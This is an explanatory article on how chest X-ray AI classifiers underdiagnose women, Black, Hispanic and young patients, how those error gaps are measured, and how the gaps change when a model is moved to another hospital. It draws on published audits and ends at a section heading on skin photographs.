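# Underdiagnosis by medical imaging AI: why error gaps between sexes and races appear when a model moves to another hospital

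## What is underdiagnosis by an AI model, and how is it measured?

An AI model underdiagnoses a patient when it classifies them as healthy even though they have a disease. The models in this research are image classifiers, neural networks that researchers train on large archives of medical images, each labeled with what it shows, so that the network can label new images. Most of the research uses chest X-rays, which *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes as the most common imaging examination in the world.

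Every classifier misses some disease, but it misses more in some groups of patients than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models trained on a large Boston collection wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were women, Black or Hispanic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, showed that such a gap can appear when a model moves from the source hospital, where its training data came from, to a target hospital elsewhere. Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers run the model on images a second hospital has already stored and count the errors. Far less comes from tools that doctors were using on patients at the time.

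### From an X-ray to a decision

A classifier produces scores, which are then turned into a diagnosis. Irvin and colleagues trained models that take one chest X-ray and output a probability for each of 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The other two are "Support Devices", for tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". When a patient has several views, the model keeps the highest probability for each label.

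The decision threshold is the score above which an output counts as a "yes". Suppose an X-ray gets a score of 0.62 for "No Finding". The model classifies the patient as healthy if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Raising the "No Finding" threshold leads to fewer sick patients being classified as healthy, but more healthy patients being classified as sick. No threshold removes both errors unless the scores separate the sick from the healthy perfectly.

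Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose a single threshold for all patients, the one that maximises the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and the share of true cases it finds. Yang and colleagues applied the same rule separately to each combination of dataset, disease, training method and demographic attribute. Maximising F1 is a common convention, but it gives equal weight to a sick patient called healthy and a healthy patient called sick, and in a hospital those two errors rarely do equal harm.

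### Which error is the missed disease

A false positive in medicine is usually a false alarm, but for the "No Finding" label it is a missed problem, because a positive result means that nothing is wrong.

| Label | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| "No Finding" | A sick patient called healthy: a missed disease | A healthy patient called sick: a false alarm |
| A disease, e.g. pneumothorax | A patient without pneumothorax flagged as having it: a false alarm | A patient with pneumothorax not flagged: a missed disease |

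The meaning of "a higher false-positive rate in women" depends on the label. For "No Finding", it means that the model misses a larger share of sick women, while for pneumothorax it means that the model wrongly flags a larger share of women who don't have a collapsed lung.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measure underdiagnosis by the false-positive rate for "No Finding" because a patient whom the model wrongly calls healthy may never have the mistake corrected. A patient given the wrong disease label still reaches a clinician, who can use symptoms and other tests to correct it. Yang and colleagues also use this rate, and for individual diseases they use the false-negative rate, counting a gap in either as underdiagnosis. The two rates are closely related, but a patient whose pneumothorax the model misses may still be flagged for another condition.

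"No Finding" also means less than "healthy". In CheXpert, the Stanford collection from Irvin and colleagues, software reads the radiologist's written report and assigns "No Finding" when the report mentions no abnormality as present or possible. The label depends on the list of abnormalities and on the software. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) searched reports at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for eight diseases and counted 84,312 of 108,948 images as normal. After they extended the list to fourteen and updated the text mining, 60,412 of 112,120 images had no listed finding.

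### Measuring the gap

The underdiagnosis rate of a group is the share of its sick patients whom the model calls "No Finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

underdiagnosis rate of group *s* = P(Ŷ = 1 | *s*, Y = 0)

Here Y is the true "No Finding" label, so that Y = 0 means the patient is sick, and Ŷ is the model's decision. Healthy patients do not enter the calculation at all. The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between two groups' rates, in percentage points. With round, invented numbers:

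| | Sick patients | Called "No Finding" | Underdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Men | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Gap | | | 5 points |

How far to trust a gap of this size depends on the number of sick patients in each group. With 400 per group, a rough 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fit the sample reasonably well) runs from just below zero to a little over 10 points, so chance alone could nearly account for the difference. With 4,000 per group and the same rates, the interval shrinks to about 3.3 to 6.7 points. According to *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, the precision of the share of true cases found depends on the number of cases in the smaller group, not on that group's total size. The number of cases matters most when researchers combine attributes such as sex, race and age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left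 out subgroups of fifteen or fewer.

The overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model does not label "No Finding", which is the false-negative rate for that label. Comparing it with the underdiagnosis rate helps to distinguish two faults. If a model just makes more random errors on women's X-rays, both rates should be higher for women. If it is biased towards calling women healthy, their underdiagnosis rate rises and their overdiagnosis rate falls.

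### Other yardsticks

Unlike the underdiagnosis rate, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report an average of 0.834 across the labels of the Boston data. Two groups can have the same AUROC but different underdiagnosis rates. If every woman's "No Finding" score were 0.1 higher, the ranking among women and their AUROC would stay the same, but more women who are sick would cross a shared threshold and be wrongly labeled healthy.

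Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition or carries a label. It matters because the same score can mean different things depending on how common the disease is.

Calibration is the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the condition occurs. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a model as calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group given probability *z* of having a condition, about a fraction *z* have it. For example, about 30% of women given a 30% risk should be ill, and likewise for men. To measure miscalibration, auditors sort patients into bins by predicted risk, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of patients. The result is the expected calibration error.

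Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, is the condition that two groups have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = *y*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

The women and men in the table do not meet this condition, whatever their overdiagnosis rates, because their underdiagnosis rates differ (20% and 15%). Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires equal underdiagnosis rates but allows overdiagnosis rates to differ.

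### Why the yardsticks conflict

If prevalence differs between groups, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to pass all these tests at once.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 400 sick in group A and 200 in group B. The model satisfies equalized odds: in both groups it calls 20% of the sick patients healthy and 10% of the healthy patients sick. In group A, it labels 80 sick and 540 healthy patients "No Finding", so 80 of those 620 labels are wrong, or 13%. In group B, it gives that label to 40 sick and 720 healthy patients, so 40 of 760 are wrong, or 5%. A doctor can therefore rely on "No Finding" much more in group B, even though the model's error rates for sick and for healthy patients are the same in both groups.

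Now suppose the hospital requires an all-clear to be equally reliable in both groups. To match group A's level while keeping group B's false-alarm rate at 10%, the model would have to miss 107 of group B's 200 sick patients, an underdiagnosis rate of 53%. If underdiagnosis stayed at 20% instead, the model would have to call 530 of the 800 healthy patients sick. Neither option is acceptable in a clinic. The remaining option is to leave group B's results unchanged and improve the model in group A until it misses only 30 of the 400 sick patients there, with no extra false alarms. All-clears would then be equally reliable, but the underdiagnosis rates would be 7.5% in group A and 20% in group B.

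Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation behind these figures while studying scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In terms of "No Finding" it reads:

underdiagnosis rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − overdiagnosis rate)

Here *p* is the share of the group that truly has no finding, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of all-clears that are right. If *p* differs between two groups and PPV does not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works through the case in which PPV and one error rate match, which makes the other error rate differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel theorem for scores without any threshold. Scores can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among the sick and among the healthy, only if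 prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. Satisfying all three conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases.

This conflict appears in real models. Among the "No Finding" classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained, those with smaller underdiagnosis gaps between the sexes tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.73. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that women and younger patients were underdiagnosed more often, but that an all-clear tended to be more reliable for them. They attribute this to prevalence, since far fewer of the young patients were sick. Two studies of the same model could therefore name opposite groups as disadvantaged if one reported only predictive value and the other only underdiagnosis. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) observes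 that comparisons between groups implicitly treat a difference in performance as evidence of a difference in model quality. When prevalence differs between groups, however, at least one measure of performance is certain to differ too.

### Where a missed disease costs most

No model can satisfy every criterion, so the choice of criterion has to depend on the clinical use, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. For chest X-rays, researchers most often have in mind triage, in which software sorts patients by urgency before a doctor looks. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) point out in *PadChest* that many radiologists read more than 100 X-ray studies a day, and propose that models could reorder the reading list so that critical cases come first.

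In such a queue, a healthy patient whom the model flags moves forward and takes up a radiologist's time. A sick patient with a false "No Finding" moves back and waits, and nobody knows that there is a reason to hurry. In the worked example, 80 sick women and 60 sick men would go to the back. Because of this delay, both Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues and Yang and colleagues put underdiagnosis ahead of the other measures, and the former hold that groups should have equal underdiagnosis rates even when the disease is rarer in one of them. Where a radiologist reads every image promptly and the model only adds a second opinion, the radiologist may still catch the miss.

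### The public X-ray collections

Five public collections supply most of the evidence on chest X-rays. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe the Boston images in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, and Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) describe the Vietnamese ones in *VinDr-CXR*. The shares of images labeled "No Finding" below are for the images that Yang and colleagues used.

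| Collection | Hospital | Period | Images | Source of labels | "No Finding" | Race available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Software reading reports | 39.8% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Software reading reports | 10.0% | Yes |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Software reading reports | 53.8% | No |
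| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | Physicians for 27% of reports, software for the rest | 34.9% | No |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 2018–2020 | 18,000 | Radiologists reading the images | 41.2% | No |

These datasets cover very different groups of patients. The Boston images come from people who passed through the emergency department. The NIH hospital admits patients because they have an illness that its institutes are studying, and its collection holds only frontal views. About 70% of the full 18,000 VinDr-CXR images are labeled "No finding". The 41.2% in the table covers only the 6,354 images that Yang and colleagues used after excluding patients without a recorded age or sex.

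The labels differ in quality as well. When a radiologist checked the Boston software's labels on 687 reports, only 38% of its "No Finding" labels were correct. Johnson and colleagues had deliberately included many reports of disease in that sample, which makes the figure lower than it would be for routine reports, but "No Finding" was still among the software's weakest labels.

All five collections record sex and age for at least some patients. Race is available only for Boston, where researchers link the X-rays to a separate database of hospital records, and for Stanford, which publishes race labels in a separate file. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that the Boston hospital collected race only for patients who reached intensive care, so around 100,000 X-rays lack it. Researchers using these collections can therefore follow a gap between men and women from Boston to California, Spain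 or Vietnam, but they can follow a gap between Black and white patients only between Boston and Stanford.

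## Which patients do models miss more often at the hospital that trained them?

A model can miss some groups of patients more often than others even at the hospital that trained it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found high underdiagnosis rates in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Audits of newer models mostly find the same gaps by age and race, but their results for sex differ.

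### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the Boston, Stanford and NIH collections, and a fourth on all 707,626 images together, using only the eight labels that the three collections share. Each model was a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The team split each collection at random and kept 6% to 10% of the images for testing, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The test patients therefore came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so a change of hospital cannot explain the gaps.

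The team trained each model five times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training, and averaged the error rates. The five runs show how much a gap depends on those choices. But all five used the same test patients, so the confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty from which patients were in the test set.

The models received only the images. The researchers used sex, age, race and insurance afterwards to count errors in each group, applying the same threshold to all groups. They treated findings labeled "uncertain" as absent, so the study counted patients as sick only if they had at least one definite finding.

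| Training and test data | Test images | Sex with the highest underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 36,421 | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 22,274 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 6,373 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | 65,068 | Women | 0–20 |

The team had race and insurance data only for Boston, where the model missed sick Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients more often than others. They left out patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, because that group is so much older than the others.

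In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found that the Boston underdiagnosis rate differed by 12.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest of four groups defined by race and sex together. Chance alone produces some gap, even when a model works equally well for every group, because each rate comes from a limited number of images. For groups of this size, they estimated this chance gap at 1.7 points, or 3.6 points after adjusting for patients with several X-rays.

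Miss rates were often higher for patients in two of the affected groups than for patients in only one. The Boston model missed sick Hispanic women more often than sick white women. The highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the disadvantages were not simply additive, and the smallest overlapping groups did not consistently have the highest miss rates.

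The missed patients were also more likely than sick patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion, which suggests that some diseases are harder for the model to detect.

### Why the errors do not look like noise

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that in Boston, women and patients under 20 had the highest underdiagnosis rates and the lowest overdiagnosis rates. The same inverse pattern held in the overlapping groups. If the model had made more random errors on these patients, their overdiagnosis rates would have been high too. They concluded that the model leaned towards labelling these patients healthy.

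There is good evidence that the gaps are not just noise, but the pattern does not identify a cause. When all patients share one threshold, anything that raises a whole group's "No Finding" scores will produce this pattern. Critics have since argued that faulty labels or confounding could create an apparent gap. The researchers who found the gaps suspect the training data. The labels come from doctors' reports, and doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups. For instance, Black patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease go undiagnosed more often than white patients. A model trained on such reports could repeat the doctors' misses and add its own. If the data are the cause, other algorithms trained on the same data should show similar gaps, while hospitals in countries with different insurance systems might not.

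### The NIH exception

In the NIH data, the model missed sick men more often than sick women, and patients over 80 more often than any other age group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the rate for the over-80s comes from only 37 test images. At that sample size, a measured rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 45%, so this group's ranking is unreliable.

Their other explanations are that the collection has only frontal images, that it was labelled with different software and for a different list of diseases, and that its patients were specially selected and so may be less varied than those of an ordinary hospital.

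Later results suggest that the NIH pattern is not stable. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested newer networks on the same collection and found underdiagnosis rates 0.8 to 4.1 points higher in women than in men. Patients aged 60 to 80 had lower rates than those aged 40 to 60. The 2021 result for NIH men may therefore depend on the model, sample or threshold as much as on the hospital.

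### The make-up of the training data

A model may do badly on a group because its training data contain too few examples of that group. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this for sex in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks on sets of NIH X-rays in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women, kept the number of cases of each disease equal for men and women, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

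Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC in women than models trained only on women, and models trained only on women had a lower AUROC in men than models trained only on men. Even a 25/75 split significantly lowered the average AUROC for the less represented sex compared with an even split. Models trained on a balanced set performed about as well for each sex as models trained only on that sex. The researchers saw the same tendency in CheXpert and with two other types of network, and they attribute it to anatomical differences that change the images.

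However, this mechanism applies only when a group has too few images. Women supply 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 41% of the CheXpert images, far more than 25%. The 2021 models still missed sick women more often in both collections. Larrazabal and colleagues also measured only AUROC, not underdiagnosis.

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked at race, age and insurance as well as sex, using nearly the same models as the 2021 study. For each label, they calculated every group's true-positive rate, the share of true cases that the model finds. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, averaged over all labels.

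| Attribute | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.2 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 |
| Age | 24.5 | 27.0 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Race | 22.6 | – | – | – |
| Insurance | 10.0 | – | – | – |

In Boston, the model found a smaller share of cases in women than in men for 10 of the 13 labels other than "No Finding". The share it found in Hispanic patients was below the median of the race groups for 9 of the 13 labels, and the share it found in Medicaid patients was below the median of the insurance groups for 10.

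The direction of these gaps is more informative than their size. The age gap for emphysema in the NIH data was 100 points, so the model found every case in one age group and none in another. That is hardly possible unless one of the groups had very few cases, and patients over 80 make up only 1% of the NIH images. Comparing the best group with the worst also gives larger gaps when there are more groups, so the age and race gaps are not directly comparable with the sex gaps.

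The team then checked whether the model did worse on a disease in groups that supplied few of its cases. Only 6 of 33 correlations were statistically significant, and the team doubts that adding more patients from a disadvantaged group would be enough to close its gap. The model trained on all three collections had the smallest gaps for sex and age, which the team sees as a reason to pool data from several hospitals. But that model predicted only eight labels, so part of the improvement may come from those labels being easier to predict.

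### Foundation models

Many newer classifiers build on a foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. Developers often leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on its features, the list of numbers it produces for each image.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, audited a proprietary model whose pretraining included more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. They used Stanford images to train three classifiers on the model's features and compared them with a DenseNet-121 trained on the same images. They resampled the test patients so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence, and set every threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over the whole sample. They measured performance with Youden's J, the true-positive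 rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

For "No Finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in Black patients. The DenseNet had smaller disparities and performed better overall, so the other model's much larger pretraining set did not help here. Age and prevalence are unlikely to explain the drop, since the resampling evened them out. But J combines both kinds of error, so a lower value can mean more missed disease, more false alarms or both.

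Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis directly in a sample of 15,000 Stanford patients, 3,000 of them for testing. They trained classifiers on two foundation models. BiomedCLIP was trained on captioned biomedical images, and RAD-DINO is specialised for radiology. The table shows how many percentage points higher the underdiagnosis rate was in each group than in its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
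|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60–80 | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| 40–60 | 60–80 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Black patients | White patients | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Women | Men | near 0 | near 0 |

The gap between Black and white patients seen in Boston also appears at this second hospital, and the age gap matches the 2021 study. The result for sex differs from that study, whose model missed sick women more often in the same Stanford collection. The two studies used different networks, samples and rules for setting the threshold, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

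In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham and Nguyen (2026) studied chest X-ray classifiers meant to recognise many rare findings. Changing how they set the classification thresholds lowered the share of rare findings missed from 87% to 74%. It also reduced misses in the worst-off group when patients were grouped by sex, age, race and insurance.

### General-purpose models

Commercial AI models that accept text and images can also read X-rays, although they are not approved medical devices. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and April 2026. It used 1,500 Stanford images for each of three conditions: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). In each set, half the images came from women, half showed the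 condition, and the two sexes had similar ages. Each model had to answer "present" or "absent" and give its confidence.

None of the nine comparisons showed a clear difference between the sexes in the share of cases found. The differences ranged from 3.5 percentage points in favour of women to 2.7 in favour of men, and every confidence interval included zero. Some of the intervals were about 14 points wide, so these comparisons could have missed a gap of five points.

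The two clearest differences between the sexes were in false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly cleared 49% of the men without cardiomegaly but only 41% of the women, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly cleared 50% of the men without edema but only 42% of the women. Both models wrongly flagged women more often than men, which is the opposite of underdiagnosis. The study did not compare races.

The models' overall error rates were much larger than any difference between the sexes. GPT-5.4 had the highest AUROC for edema, 0.836, yet answered "present" for only 4% of the patients who had it. A model that misses nearly every patient with a condition is useless for triage, even if it misses men and women at the same rate.

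*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) instead kept the cases the same and varied the patient's stated race and sex. The researchers gave 286 radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under eight combinations of race and sex and with three styles of prompt. When the models received images as well as text, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 48.3% and 51.4%, Claude's between 24.1% and 26.5%, and Gemini's between 24.7% and 28.9%. A patient's stated race and sex made little difference to average accuracy. Because every group had the same cases, this design cannot show whether a model reads real X-rays of Black women less well than those of white men.

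### A vision-language model and three radiologists

A gap in a model's errors is more worrying if radiologists reading the same images do not share it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero was trained on Boston X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it compares how well an image matches a sentence stating that the patient has pneumonia with how well it matches one stating that the patient does not.

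On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists at detecting pleural effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest around the heart), with AUROCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But for all three findings, its rate of missed cases differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The difference was especially large between white men and Black women.

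The sample is small for this comparison. Black patients account for about 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 images of Black patients, and fewer still with any one disease. The published p-values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, which cannot make up for a lack of patients. Averaging three radiologists also smooths out their individual errors but not the model's. The finding that CheXzero had larger gaps than human readers is plausible but needs a larger test.

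The evidence from Boston covers far more patients. For "No Finding", CheXzero underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. As in 2021, the groups with high underdiagnosis tended to have low overdiagnosis. CheXzero was not trained on the labels that software extracted from the reports, so it cannot have learned the gap from errors in those labels. Those errors could still have affected the measured gap, because the test used the same labels to determine which patients were sick.

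Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in the Spanish PadChest collection. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 findings. For 45 findings, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, a finding with only 102 images.

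On Boston test images, CheXzero and a conventional DenseNet trained on disease labels had almost the same AUROC for "No Finding" (0.85 and 0.84), but CheXzero had smaller gaps for every attribute and task. On the collections from Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam, the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps.

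## What happens to the gap when a model is moved to another hospital?

When a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's images, the underdiagnosis gap can appear, grow, shrink or change direction. The gap at the source hospital is a poor predictor of which will happen. In the largest test so far, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models on one hospital's images and ran them on stored images from others.

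### A gap that appears after the move

In their worked example, Yang and colleagues trained a "No Finding" model on Stanford's CheXpert collection, using ordinary training with no step to equalise errors between groups, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. At Stanford, the underdiagnosis rate was 0.1 percentage points lower in women than in men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Boston, it was 3.2 percentage points higher in women.

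The model did worse in Boston than at Stanford for both sexes. Its underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients it called healthy, rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 points in men.

Yang and colleagues split a gap at the target hospital into the part that was already there at the source and the part that came with the move:

target gap = source gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

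Each change is the group's rate at the target minus its rate at the source. With women as group 1, the sum is −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, which is 0.2 below the reported 3.2. Rounding the four published figures to one decimal place can create a difference of at most 0.2, so rounding can only just explain the discrepancy.

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any measure calculated separately for each group, but it doesn't explain why women's rate rose more than men's. Almost none of the Boston gap existed at Stanford, so closing the Stanford gap would have done nothing for women in Boston. A model can also miss more patients while the gap stays the same. If both rates had risen by 3.9 points, the gap would still have been −0.1, but the model would have missed many more patients of both sexes.

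The move may not have created the whole gap. A model that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained on Boston images also missed sick women there more often than sick men. Something about Boston's patients, images or labels may therefore make disease in women harder for any model to detect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run a Stanford-trained and a Boston-trained model on the same Boston images, with the same rule for setting the threshold. The decomposition can't separate them because it compares one model's results at two hospitals.

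### Which threshold did the model use in Boston?

How much of the rise a hospital could prevent depends partly on the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues set the F1 threshold separately for each dataset, but they do not say whether that includes the target dataset. They may have set it on Stanford images and kept it for Boston, as a hospital would if it installed the model as delivered, or they may have chosen a new one using Boston's labels.

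The choice matters because the "No Finding" label is about four times as common in the Boston images as in the Stanford ones. The F1 rule generally gives a lower cutoff score when a label is more common, so the model clears more patients, including sick ones.

Two details suggest that the threshold stayed the same, though neither is conclusive. The team wanted to mimic a hospital whose data nobody had seen during development, and the rate in men hardly moved, although a much lower threshold should have raised it noticeably. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the change to a "shift in the operating point", the model's position on the curve that trades one kind of error against the other. Such a shift could occur with the old threshold or a new one.

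If the threshold stayed the same, a hospital in Boston's position might have reversed some of the increase by raising it, though this would have caused more false alarms. If the team had already re-tuned the threshold, the 3.2-point gap would remain even after that adjustment.

### Thousands of models

A single example could be a fluke, so Yang and colleagues also ran a much larger test in the opposite direction, training on Boston images and testing elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models, covering every combination of:

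- four tasks ("No Finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly)
- four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together)
- six training methods, five of them meant to make models fairer or more robust
- twelve settings of the training parameters
- three random seeds

They merged the outside collections from Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam into one target dataset, along with 11,582 images that other researchers had assembled for a pneumothorax competition.

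For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, they tested whether a model's results in Boston predicted its results on the target data. In all 16 pairs, models that ranked patients well in Boston, as measured by AUROC, also tended to do so elsewhere. But the correlation between source gap and target gap was negative in five pairs, positive but weak (below 0.5) in three, and stronger in the other eight.

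| Task | Attribute | Correlation between source gap and target gap | What it means for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Age | 0.98 | The models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere |
| Pneumothorax | Sex and race | −0.50 | Models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere |

These correlations measure how consistently the models rank by gap, not how large the gaps are. With a correlation of 0.98, every model's age gap could still have doubled or halved at the new hospitals. But a developer who picked the model with the smallest age gap in Boston would have picked well for the other hospitals. For pneumothorax, this method would tend to select a worse model.

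The same is true of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For cardiomegaly, the team identified the models with the smallest gap between Black and white patients at each level of AUROC in Boston, but other models often had a better trade-off on the target data.

When a model moves to another hospital, its overall accuracy may hold up better than its fairness because a gap is a small difference between two larger numbers. In the worked example, the underdiagnosis rate changed by a few points in one sex and by less than one point in the other. Changes of that size may have little effect on how the model ranks patients overall, yet they widened the sex gap from almost nothing to 3.2 points. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, says hospitals should evaluate any outside model on their own data because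 a developer's assurances of fairness may not hold there.

### How far the large test can be trusted

The negative correlation for pneumothorax is based on little data. Its p-value of 0.0044 corresponds to about 30 models. If those models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.73 and −0.18, but they share training images and test patients.

The gap between white men and Black women is also measured on few patients, because only those with a pneumothorax count. Black women account for 2.6% of the Stanford images, and 8.7% of all Stanford images show a pneumothorax. If the condition is as common in Black women as in everyone else, about 500 of the images show a Black woman with a pneumothorax, and about 75 of those are in the 15% that the team set aside for testing. With 75 images, a measured miss rate of 30% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points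 in either direction.

Merging the target hospitals can also make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. Lotfinia and colleagues tested race gaps in each hospital separately for this reason. In their chest X-ray test data, all 552 Hispanic patients and 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford.

In Yang and colleagues' merged data, only the Stanford images record race, so differences between hospitals cannot be mistaken for differences between races. But going by the shares the study lists, the NIH supplied about 40% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 and only about 1% of those of patients over 80. The age gap in the merged data, including the one behind the correlation of 0.98, is therefore partly a comparison between the NIH and other hospitals.

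The evidence on race is even more limited, because it comes from two US hospitals. In another part of the study, on choosing a model, the team tested 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Only eight of those can involve race, and all eight use Stanford patients. Nobody can tell from these collections whether a gap between Black and white patients in Boston would persist at a third US hospital or in another country.

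### Gaps that stay when the hospital changes

A model with clear gaps at the hospital where it was trained may well still have them at another. CheXzero, the vision-language model trained on Boston X-rays, had clear gaps there by sex, race and age. In their 2025 audit, Yang and colleagues found that these gaps remained consistent on images from Stanford, the NIH and Vietnam, though they could check race only at Stanford. A gap may also appear after the move in a model that had none before.

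The same team's results for 48 findings in the Spanish collection are less useful for judging the effect of a move. The audit gives no matching Boston figures for most of those findings, so it can't show whether their gaps grew or shrank when the model moved to Spain.

Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 classifiers from nine image encoders, networks that turn an X-ray into a list of numbers, and tested them without changing them on patients from two hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford. They measured how often the models falsely flagged a disease, not how often they missed one. At one hospital, the difference between race groups was statistically significant for 107 of the 117 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, it was significant for 54 models, with a median of 6.

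The team divided both collections into training and test parts, so this did not test a move to an unseen hospital. Still, a hospital that relied only on the other's audit would have misjudged the size of its own race gap by a factor of about two.

### Skin photographs and intensive care

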